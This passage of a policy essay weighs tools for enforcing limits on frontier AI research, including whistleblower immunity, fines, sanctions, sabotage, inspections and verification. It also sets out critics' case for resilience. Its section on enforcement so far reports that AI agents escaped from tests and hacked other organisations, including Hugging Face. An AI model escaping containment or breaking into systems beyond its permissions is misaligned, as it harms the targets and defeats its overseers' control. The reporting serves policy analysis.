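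Severe penalties can discourage people from reporting violations. An engineer who has already worked on a banned project for six months may want to report it, but doing so could mean confessing to a crime. Competition authorities deal with this by giving immunity to the first member of a cartel that comes forward. *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Nathan Miller, 2009) found that discoveries of cartels rose around the time the United States made its offer more generous in 1993, then fell below their earlier level, as one would expect if the offer first exposed existing cartels and then discouraged new ones. An AI law could offer similar immunity at almost no cost, as long as the people who ran the project couldn't claim it too.

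### Fines, lost licences and shutdown orders

A fine works only if somebody can collect it. Privacy regulators in France, Italy, Greece and the Netherlands have fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, about €90 million in total for collecting pictures of people's faces. The company has no office in the European Union. In 2025 noyb, an Austrian privacy group, complained that Clearview had ignored the fines.

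Losing a licence can hurt a firm far more than a fine. In June 2002 a jury convicted Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, of obstructing justice. The judge fined the firm $500,000, but the conviction also meant that it could no longer audit listed companies, and the firm, which had employed about 85,000 people, collapsed. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then almost nothing was left of the firm.

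Andersen's fate is unusual. Gabriel Markoff (2013), in *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*, found no listed company that had failed because of a federal conviction between 2001 and 2010. Most companies can keep operating with a criminal record, but an auditor can lose the permission it needs to work. The charters in the Sanders-Casar bill would put AI companies in the same position, which would make the threat powerful and a mistake very damaging.

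A shutdown order reduces what a company gains from a violation, so it can deter a company that would be willing to pay a fine. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo storage company, delete facial recognition models it had trained on customers' pictures without proper consent. A regulator could also order an AI laboratory to delete a model trained with a banned method. The laboratory's staff would still know the method, so the regulator would have to keep monitoring the laboratory.

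Regulators can also issue such orders before they finish investigating. In March 2023 Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later, after it made changes including new privacy information and age checks. That was much faster than the Google case, but millions of people who had done nothing wrong lost access in the meantime.

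### Sanctions against states

In a talk on the draft treaty, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) describes steps that governments could take against a country that broke the rules or refused to join. They could first demand more inspections, as the 2015 nuclear deal did with Iran. They could then impose economic sanctions, visa bans and asset freezes, and destroy AI infrastructure as a last resort.

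Experts disagree sharply about how often economic sanctions work. The best-known estimate comes from Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott, in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*. They gave each case two marks from 1 to 4, one for how far the target gave way and one for how much the sanctions contributed, and multiplied them:

success score = policy result × contribution of sanctions

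One study counted sanctions as successful if they scored 9 or more out of a possible 16. By this measure, sanctions succeeded in 40 of 115 cases between 1914 and 1990, or about a third.

In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, Robert Pape (1997) reviewed the 40 cases counted as successes and accepted only five, which would make the success rate about 4%. He argued that force or the threat of it had settled 18 of the others. He found no evidence in another eight that the target had made the demanded concessions, judged that six were not economic sanctions, and considered three unclear.

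Much of this disagreement is about what counts as success. Pape asked whether sanctions work on their own, while Hufbauer and his co-authors gave them credit for helping alongside other pressure. The Hufbauer group's question is more relevant to a treaty's members, who would use several kinds of pressure at once. But Pape's count is a good reason not to expect sanctions to replace force.

The 2007 edition of Hufbauer's book covers 204 cases and again finds that sanctions succeeded in about a third of them. The success rate was 51% when the sanctions aimed at a modest policy change and about 30% for most of the larger goals. Abandoning a project that a government thinks will decide its future would be a very large concession.

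Counting only the sanctions that governments imposed may understate their value, because the most effective threats never have to be carried out. Nicholas Miller argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that since the late 1970s, when the United States made sanctions against nuclear proliferators a credible threat, countries that depended on American trade and aid have mostly avoided starting weapons programmes, and that those that went ahead had less to lose from sanctions. If he is right, the same threat could keep many countries out of an AI race but do little to stop the most determined.

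North Korea is the obvious example of a determined state. The UN Security Council first imposed sanctions after North Korea's nuclear test in 2006, and the country has tested five more bombs since. Scher stresses that most countries comply with the sanctions, in that they don't help fund the weapons programme. Their compliance probably made the programme slower and more expensive but didn't end it.

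The United States and China together produce over 40% of the world's output, so their joint sanctions would be hard for almost any other country to bear. Scher and colleagues rely on that pressure to bring reluctant countries into the treaty. Sanctions look much weaker against either of the treaty's two founders. American chip controls already apply to China, and a penalty already in force can't deter much unless the United States offers to lift it.

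### Sabotage and force

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that states would sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate the world through AI. If every government expects sabotage, none has much reason to make such an attempt. The paper's authors are Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

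The sabotage could begin with spying and covert interference with training runs, then escalate to open cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, and finally to bombing. Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to agree on how this escalation would work and to build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They also favour more transparency to reduce the risk that somebody attacks a harmless project.

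One clear advantage of sabotage over sanctions is that it doesn't require the target to change its mind. A site with 100,000 chips is difficult to hide, needs a constant supply of power and cooling, and would take a long time to replace. This makes the threat of sabotage against a large, known data centre fairly believable.

The threat of attack is much less believable against research. An attacker can't bomb a cluster it hasn't found, and an algorithm survives the destruction of the computer it was tested on. If the owner of a large training run stores a copy of the partly trained model elsewhere every day, an attack destroys the chips but erases at most one day of training.

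Iran's nuclear programme is a discouraging precedent. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, may have destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz around 2009, but Iran replaced them and continued enriching uranium. In June 2025 the two countries bombed Iran's main nuclear sites and did heavy damage. Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and inspectors could no longer account for much of what remained, including about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched close to weapons grade.

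An attack can create the programme it was meant to prevent. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) argues that Iraq had no organised nuclear weapons programme at the time and started a secret one in response.

The threat of attack also makes less intrusive tools less effective, because a government that declares its data centres to inspectors gives its rivals a list of targets, and so may hide some. An attacker also has to decide when a rival is too close to superintelligence. Nobody knows where that line is, whereas a nuclear attack is unmistakable. A mistake about AI as large as the one about Iraq's weapons in 2003 could start a war between nuclear powers.

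### Would a ban stop 90% of the research?

Scher gives one of the few numerical estimates of what these penalties might achieve. He expects that making frontier AI research a crime would cut effort on it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. He calls the estimate informal and "speculative", and says it depends on how credible the enforcement is.

The estimate rests on general reasoning, since there are no data on banning AI research. Most people and companies obey the law, partly because they fear punishment, a claim for which Scher cites Nagin's 2013 review. Restricted research would also carry a stigma, and investors would withdraw. Nagin's work supports the idea that likely punishment deters crime, but it doesn't show how much a ban would shrink an industry.

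The results of other bans have varied widely. *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* (Miron and Zwiebel, 1991) estimates that Americans' alcohol consumption fell to about 30% of its earlier level at first, then recovered to 60% or 70%. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 has led countries to phase out about 99% of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Few companies made those chemicals, and substitutes were available. When emissions of one of them unexpectedly rose in the 2010s, scientists used air measurements to trace much of the increase to eastern China.

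Like the ozone-destroying chemicals, frontier AI has few large producers, but it offers far greater rewards and has no good substitute. In his 2025 talk, Scher contrasts a market of around $10 billion for the chemicals with Nvidia's value of $4 trillion. This exaggerates the gap because it compares sales with a company's market value, but the gap is still huge.

For large commercial projects, a fall to 1–10% seems plausible. A listed company can't secretly spend billions on something illegal for long, and its investors and lawyers would probably stop it before the police did. Experiments that cost a few hundred dollars would be harder to suppress. The estimate is a poor guide to what governments would do, and a single state that cheated could push the total above 10%.

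Losing most researchers might also slow progress by less than the drop in effort suggests, because many of them now duplicate each other's work. The table shows how long it would take for the compute needed for a given capability to fall tenfold, starting from Ho and colleagues' estimate that it falls sixfold a year. The last column assumes that progress depends on the square root of effort, an invented rule that allows for duplication.

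| Effort remaining | If progress is proportional to effort | If progress follows the square root of effort |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 10% | 13 years | 4 years |
| 1% | 129 years | 13 years |

So even if Scher is right, the delay from the ban could last from four years to more than a century. It could be shorter than four years if the people who carried on were unusually talented, or if AI systems did most of their work.

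### Enforcement against AI developers so far

No government has yet punished anyone for restricted AI research, because no such restriction is in force. The strongest action so far against a frontier developer restricted access to finished models. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its models Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time, according to *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus.

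According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the government worried that users could bypass the safeguards that limit Fable 5's help with hacking. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written evidence. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that an administration official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns. The government had not published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* appeared, which made the dispute hard for outsiders to judge.

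Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls less than three weeks later, citing a new evaluation of the "diversion risks" in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The Foreign Policy In Focus commentary argues that the order was hard to sustain while similar capabilities were available elsewhere. But Anthropic had agreed to extra safeguards, so the order may have achieved its purpose. Either way, a declared company obeyed within a day, which no fine could have achieved. It did so without a public hearing, and its customers bore much of the burden.

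The European Commission is moving more slowly. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents had escaped from tests and hacked other organisations. The Commission says it is still assessing their replies. Formal investigations could begin in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

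The case could settle whether the AI Act applies to research. Both incidents happened during testing, and the act exempts research. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers had already questioned the act's scope in October. If the lawyers are right, the Commission could fine a company for selling a dangerous model but not for losing control of one in the laboratory.

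California's law has already run into a similar gap. State officials said that the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, says Governor Gavin Newsom should have accepted his stricter original bill. Illinois has joined California and New York in passing a frontier AI law (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026), but no fines under any of the three are publicly known. Even SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would be less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for the large developers that face its strictest duties.

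## How intrusiveness trades off against effectiveness

The last column of this table gives the kind of evidence for each tool and what that evidence suggests, because researchers have studied some tools closely and found that they work badly. A comparison study compares firms or people who faced a tool with similar ones who didn't. The ratings for intrusiveness and cost are rough judgements.

| Tool | Intrusiveness | Cost | Readiness | Violator it suits | Evidence |
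|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations and records | Low | Low | Ready | Declared organisations | Historical record: poor without checks |
| Signed attestations | Low | Low | Ready | Declared organisations | Comparison studies: mixed |
| Pre-registration | Medium | Medium | Within months | Careless organisations | Historical record: poor without penalties |
| Whistleblower rewards | Low | Low | Ready | Covert projects with many staff | Comparison studies: good |
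| Satellites and trade records | Low | Medium | Ready | Large covert sites | Historical record: mixed |
| Electricity records | Medium | Medium | Ready at home, not abroad | Training hidden across many sites | Historical record and calculations: fair |
| Intercepts and spies | High | High | Ready | Covert state projects | Historical record: mixed |
| Chip register | Low | Medium | Ready with inspectors | Declared chip owners | Historical record of export controls: poor |
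| Power sensors | Medium | Medium | Prototypes | Large training runs on declared chips | Laboratory tests: good |
| Re-running training | High | Medium | Research stage | Declared organisations | Calculations only |
| AI code review | Medium | Low | Tools exist, proof of use doesn't | Declared organisations | Expert judgement |
| Scanning chatbot requests | High | Medium | Tools exist, proof of use doesn't | Users of monitored models | Expert judgement |
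| Chips limited to approved models | High | High | Not ready | Declared chip owners | Historical record of copy protection: poor |
| Routine inspections | Medium | Medium | Ready | Declared organisations | Randomised experiments: good |
| Resident auditors | High | Medium | Ready | Declared organisations | Comparison study and historical record: mixed |
| Challenge inspections and warrants | High | Medium | Need new law | Suspected sites | Historical record: mixed |
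| Interviews | Medium | Low | Ready | Known researchers | Historical record: thin |
| Monitoring software | High | Low | Ready | Staff of declared organisations | Expert judgement |
| Secured workplaces | High | High | Ready | Staff of declared organisations | Historical record: mixed |
| Polygraphs | Very high | Low | Ready | None reliably | Accuracy studies: poor |
| Sting operations | Very high | Medium | Ready | Small private groups | Single cases |
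| Publication controls | Medium | Low | Legal obstacles in the US | Universities and open developers | Comparison study: good for patents |
| Funding limits | Low | Low | Ready | Universities | Comparison studies: mixed |
| Fines | Low | Low | Ready | Declared companies | Comparison studies: good for visible violations |
| Long prison terms | Very high | High | Need new law | Individuals | Comparison studies: weak |
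| Sanctions | High | High | Ready | States that depend on trade | Historical record: disputed |

Polygraphs are the clearest example of a poor trade-off. They are far more intrusive than interviews, and the National Research Council found them too inaccurate for screening employees. Sting operations are also a worse choice than whistleblower rewards. Both make it riskier for a covert project to recruit, but rewards have better evidence and don't require the police to deceive anyone. Nagin's review suggests that governments would do better to hire investigators than to lengthen sentences that are already long. Secured workplaces are much more uncomfortable for researchers than monitoring software alone, and neither can stop a researcher from remembering an idea.

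More intrusive enforcement is sometimes more effective. Declarations alone failed against the Soviet biological weapons programme, and random safety inspections in California reduced injuries. But the gains can shrink quickly. When the regulator in Gujarat doubled its visits to factories, compliance barely improved.

### When inspectors see too much

The other side may also refuse intrusive monitoring altogether. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states seldom agree to limit weapons, even though arms races waste so much money, because inspectors who see enough to detect cheating may also learn how to attack the country they are inspecting. They call this the transparency-security trade-off. Without it, a state could remove the fear that it will cheat by letting inspectors look everywhere.

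In their model, state A offers state B better terms in some dispute, and B promises not to arm. If A detects cheating, the deal ends. Treating each round of the model as a year, B keeps its promise when:

d × [q + p × (1 − q)] × S ≥ d × q × G − k

Here q is the chance that a year of secret work succeeds, and p is the chance that A detects unsuccessful work. S is the largest reward A can offer B for complying, G is how much better off B would be with the new weapon than under punishment, k is the cost of the secret work, and d is how much next year counts compared with this one. The left side is the reward B expects to lose by cheating. B loses the reward if A detects the work, and also if the work succeeds, because the model assumes that everyone learns about the weapon after a success.

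Suppose S is 2, G is 6, k is 0.1 and d is 0.9. If secret work has a 10% chance of success each year, A must be able to detect it at least 16% of the time. If the chance of success doubles to 20%, the minimum rises to 43%.

The deal must also be safe for B. Suppose inspections good enough to detect more than 35% of cheating would reveal so much about B that A would rather attack than keep the deal. An agreement is then possible if cheating has a 10% chance of success, but not if it has a 20% chance. Coe and Vaynman show that without this security problem, some level of monitoring would always support a deal, however tempting the weapon.

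AI research looks like a hard case in this model because secret work might succeed quickly and the gain from success could be enormous. Coe and Vaynman also assume that B would reveal a new weapon at once to bargain with it, but a laboratory that had found a much better training algorithm would probably keep quiet and could then go on collecting the reward for compliance. A would therefore need a higher chance of detection than the formula gives.

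Their best historical example is Iraq. Saddam Hussein's Special Security Office was responsible for both hiding weapons programmes and keeping him alive. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had reportedly infiltrated earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discussed whether inspections would endanger the regime. He obstructed visits to his palaces and security offices even after he had given up the weapons, and the United States took this as a sign that he still had them.

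In the 1920s and 1930s, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could watch being built, but not armies or air forces. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have exposed its shortage of supplies, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". In the 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections of missile sites, then realised it didn't want Soviet inspectors in its own factories. The INF Treaty became possible after negotiators settled on narrower checks.

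These cases are convincing evidence that governments worry about the trade-off, but weaker evidence of how often the trade-off decides the outcome. The arms races in the study account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries, but Coe and Vaynman chose the cases, and each failed negotiation had other possible causes.

### Telling permitted work from forbidden work

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, explain why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. It depends on how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones, and on how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors need to see more when the uses look alike, and they will see many unrelated secrets if the technology is widely used. Vaynman and Volpe tested this on 24 weapons technologies.

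| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles since 1970: best prospects for a deal | Warships and aircraft: deals rely on spying or restricted inspections |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Nuclear technology: states accept intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones and satellites since 1970: almost no deals |

The bottom right corner is called the "dead zone". Of the five technologies in it, only biotechnology has produced an arms control treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. In 1978 American and Soviet negotiators began discussing a ban on anti-satellite weapons. The Soviets repeatedly asked to include the Space Shuttle, because a spacecraft that can repair a satellite can also wreck one. The Americans refused, but couldn't find a way to prove that the shuttle was harmless. Inspections might have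 settled the matter, but the Reagan administration later told Congress that inspections could disclose too much.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to end up in the dead zone too, and conclude that efforts to control it will face "insurmountable challenges". That conclusion goes further than their evidence, because their 24 cases leave out technologies that merely support weapons, such as microprocessors, and they describe AI as one of these.

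Their prediction also concerns agreements that separate military from civilian AI. The MIRI treaty mostly avoids this separation by banning training above 10^24 FLOP for everyone. Coe and Vaynman say the great powers of the 1920s could similarly have banned all motor vehicles, which would have made cheating much easier to spot, but the loss to the civilian economy might have been too great. The AI treaty would also give up civilian benefits to make violations easier to recognise.

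Inspection works much better for large training runs than for research, because limits on large chip clusters can mostly be enforced without exposing secrets. With research, the same piece of code might make a chatbot cheaper to run and a forbidden model cheaper to train. An inspector has to understand the research to tell whether it is legal, and by then has learned the secret.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments regulate behaviour instead of capabilities. A state could, for example, promise not to let its AI systems hack foreign power grids, and other states would watch for attacks instead of inspecting its laboratories. But they could respond only after the damage was done. That might be tolerable for hacking, but it doesn't help anyone who expects the first serious failure to be irreversible.

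### What better technology could change

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), by an Oxford-led team of 27 that includes Scher, is more hopeful. The team judges that rules about what data centres compute are unverifiable today but would become verifiable after about five years of serious effort. It is much less hopeful about AI-enabled weapons. The team deliberately assumed difficult conditions: developers could spread training across small data centres, algorithms might improve rapidly, and armies would use the same chips for secret work.

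Their proposal has three steps:

1. While a data centre works, it produces hashes (short fingerprints) of its code, data and models.
2. The owner later sends the originals, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and guard together.
3. Computers there confirm that the originals match the fingerprints, test them against the rules, and release only the result.

The fingerprints could come from security features in existing chips or from new devices on the network cables. Harack and colleagues think engineers might deploy the network devices within months, but adding new features to chips would take years. Using both would give each side two separate reasons to trust the result.

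A system like this would protect secrets much better than human inspectors can. It might also detect more, since a person standing next to a computer can learn "essentially nothing" about its calculations without special tools, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Effective AI Governance Requires Verification* (2025). Coe and Vaynman suggested a trusted third party as one way round the trade-off, but warned that a rival could infiltrate it, as the CIA reportedly did in Iraq. One side could similarly compromise a neutral data centre by secretly tampering with its hardware.

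The five-year estimate is expert judgement, and the system would cover only data centres that the inspectors know about. It would also need rules that a computer can apply, and "no training above 10^24 FLOP" is easier to apply than "no important new algorithms". So the trade-off is already mild for counting chips and could become mild for checking large computations, but it would remain severe for research.

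### Combining imperfect tools

Harack and colleagues expect governments to combine tools, since every tool has weaknesses. Suppose three tools detect 30%, 40% and 50% of violations. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

P = 1 − (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.79

Together the tools detect 79% of violations, although no single tool detects more than half. But they often fail for the same reason. Chip registers, power sensors and re-running all depend on access to known chips, so none of the three can detect a hidden cluster.

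Suppose 40% of violations happen on hidden clusters, where none of the three tools can detect them. To keep the same overall detection rates, the tools must detect 50%, 67% and 83% of the remaining violations. Together they find almost all of those, but only 58% of the total. Adding more tools that also miss hidden clusters could not raise the total above 60%.

| Combination | Share of all violations detected |
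|---|---|
| Three tools with independent failures | 79% |
| The same three tools, all blind to hidden clusters | 58% |
| Adding a fourth tool that detects 50% but has the same blind spot | 60% |
| Adding whistleblowers who report 20% of violations everywhere | 67% |

Whistleblowers help more than the fourth tool, even though they detect far fewer violations on their own. An enforcer that already monitors declared chips well should therefore spend any additional money on finding hidden projects. Accusations also need care, because analysts in 2003 had interpreted all the evidence against Iraq in light of one mistaken belief.

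### Starting light and escalating

Combining tools also multiplies false alarms. If each of the three tools flags 2% of innocent projects, about 6% will get at least one flag. Requiring flags from all three tools would almost eliminate false alarms, but would detect only 6% of violations.

A better approach is to use cheap, unintrusive tools on everyone and intrusive ones only on projects that those tools flag. Scher favours automated checks that send a case to a human only when necessary. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes a similar system, in which AI agents read a company's data and flag possible violations, while on-site inspectors question staff and examine equipment.

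The next table tracks 10,000 research projects, 50 of which break the rules. The first step uses the three tools, assuming they fail independently. In the second, inspectors examine records, which exposes 90% of the remaining violators and wrongly implicates 5% of the innocent. In the third, they search the premises, which also exposes 90% of violators but wrongly implicates only 1% of the innocent.

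| Step | Projects examined | Violators still under suspicion afterwards | Innocent projects still under suspicion afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three light tools | 10,000 | 40 | 585 |
| Records | 625 | 36 | 29 |
| Search | 65 | 32 | Fewer than 1 |

Searching all 10,000 projects would catch 45 violators instead of 32, but it would also produce about 100 false accusations and 9,950 searches of innocent people. Under escalation, most violators who escape do so at the first step, so the light tools should flag too many projects rather than too few.

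False accusations can also destroy an agreement. Coe and Vaynman note that deals become harder to sustain as false alarms become more common, because a state may be punished even if it complies. If an honest state had a 5% chance each year of a false accusation that ended the deal, the deal would have a 60% chance of lasting ten years. At 0.5% a year, the deal would have a 95% chance of lasting that long.

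The weakness of escalation is that it is slow. A month-long review of records would come too late to stop a banned training run that takes 12 days. Inspectors need permission to go straight to a search when the first evidence is strong, for example when an engineer brings them the code.

### Why delay could make enforcement harsher

How intrusive a ban must be also depends on when it begins. According to *The Closing Window*, AI would become harder to restrain if chips became more numerous and widespread, algorithms improved, or someone released a catastrophically dangerous model. People may not recognise the point of no return when it comes, so the paper recommends acting early, while the burden is still relatively small.

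The table shows how better algorithms would change the number of H100s a developer needs to reach, within 90 days, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today. It assumes the chips run at half their maximum speed and compares the sixfold and threefold yearly compute savings discussed earlier.

| Years from now | H100s needed, sixfold saving | H100s needed, threefold saving | How inspectors might find the site in the sixfold case |
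|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13,000 | 13,000 | Satellite images |
| 1 | 2,200 | 4,300 | Satellite images, with some luck |
| 2 | 360 | 1,400 | Tips, purchase records, electricity use |
| 3 | 60 | 480 | Tips and many inspections |
| 4 | 10 | 160 | Tips, searches of ordinary premises, watching researchers |

After four years at the faster rate, the cluster would be smaller than the 16 chips that the MIRI treaty lets people keep unmonitored. A government that could have relied on satellites would have to search offices and watch people. The true rate is very uncertain and may be lower for small training runs. But even at the slower rate, the site would stop being easy to detect by satellite within two years.

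Waiting also has advantages. It would give engineers time to build the privacy-preserving checks that Harack and colleagues describe, and the evidence about how dangerous AI is might improve. A government that restricted research too early could end up using crude, intrusive tools against a danger that never materialised.

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock propose a middle course in which governments prepare to regulate without yet deciding to. They think governments that wait until the risks are unmistakable to build this capacity will probably be too late to respond proportionately. They also warn that overly strict rules could push AI development into countries with less oversight. The argument about delay seems best used to support this kind of preparation. It justifies registering chips, protecting whistleblowers and funding verification research now, since these measures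 do little harm if the danger turns out to be exaggerated, but it doesn't justify monitoring thousands of scientists as a precaution.

### The danger of repression

A government that can find every AI researcher and read their messages can also use that power against its critics. Scher lists political repression, excessive surveillance and the suppression of legitimate research among the main risks of his proposals. He thinks whistleblower programmes carry little of these risks, while some other tools would need extreme care.

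How dangerous a tool is depends largely on what else it can do. A list of chip serial numbers is of little use for targeting dissidents, but a system that scans every chatbot conversation could help a great deal. Registers of scientists fall in between. After the China Initiative, many scientists of Chinese origin felt unsafe even in a democracy with independent courts, so a similar programme in an authoritarian state would be frightening.

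Scher and colleagues reply that the current course carries the greater risk of authoritarian rule. They warn that a company could control a superintelligence, and they expect more advanced AI to make mass surveillance, propaganda and police repression much more effective.

The comparison is reasonable if superintelligence is near, but if it is 50 years away, people would live under the monitoring for decades and gain little from it. The treaty would also leave existing AI models in use, and a government can already use those to read its citizens' messages in bulk. A halt would keep this kind of surveillance from improving but would not end it. The claim is more persuasive about the power of AI companies, because a ban on larger training runs would directly limit what they could build.

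*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* recommends trying hard to make restraint possible, but warns that many versions of an international halt would concentrate power, and that a badly designed one could give an advantage to authoritarian regimes. One way to reduce this danger is to prefer tools that monitor hardware over tools that monitor people, even where monitoring people would detect a little more.

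### The case against non-proliferation

Some critics think non-proliferation, which means keeping a dangerous technology out of other people's hands, is the wrong goal for AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor treat AI as a powerful but ordinary technology that will change society slowly. They want governments to focus on resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm. They argue that drastic measures based on fear of superintelligence would make things worse.

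*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) compares AI with nuclear weapons, where controls are at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs material that is hard to make. It argues that AI has no equivalent bottleneck, because the main techniques are public and rivals can match the best models within months. A government that wanted to keep dangerous models scarce would therefore have to keep tightening controls, perhaps by restricting open models, licensing every release and limiting where researchers may travel. One breakthrough that made training much cheaper could still defeat the whole system, and a society that had neglected its other defences would suffer more.

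Kapoor and Narayanan consider a government measure more extraordinary if it acts before any harm has occurred, restricts people who aren't responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The MIRI treaty does the first two, but it need not bypass normal lawmaking if legislatures approve it. Kapoor and Narayanan also ask supporters of such measures to say where they would stop. The treaty does this only partly, because it sets numerical limits on chips and training but lets officials redefine banned research later.

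Their alternative is familiar from computer security. The internet let teenagers bring down major websites, and society responded with better software, faster repairs and rewards for people who reported flaws, without restricting access to computers. Against biological attacks, they recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, measures that help whether or not an attacker uses AI.

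Kapoor and Narayanan are replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts much of their view of the economy but not their view of the risks. He argues that AI develops dangerous abilities that even its makers don't foresee, which could justify keeping some products off the market. Resilience also takes work that governments have mostly not done. Kapoor and Narayanan admit this, and blame the difficulty of getting many agencies and legislators to act together.

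The argument that AI lacks a bottleneck is only half right, because although algorithms spread easily, large numbers of advanced chips are still hard to make and hide. Rivals catch up within months partly because the leaders keep publishing their models and methods, and a worldwide halt would stop them from doing so. The argument is much stronger against one country restricting its own companies than against a treaty that includes all the main developers.

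A system with a single chokepoint is brittle. If a better algorithm can make a limit on chips ineffective, a government has to monitor research, which is intrusive, prepare for the limit to fail, or do some of both. Scher and colleagues say that bans are not usually the best way to deal with dangerous technologies, but they make an exception for superintelligence because they expect it to be uniquely dangerous.

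The two sides disagree most about what a failure would look like. If the worst case is a wave of cyberattacks or an engineered disease, spending on hospitals, software and DNA screening would probably save more lives than spending on watching researchers. But if the worst case is an AI system that can outwit everyone defending against it, better defences might only delay the outcome. Neither side can prove its forecast. DNA screening would be worth having even if Scher and colleagues are right about superintelligence, and polygraph tests for AI researchers would be a poor idea on either view.
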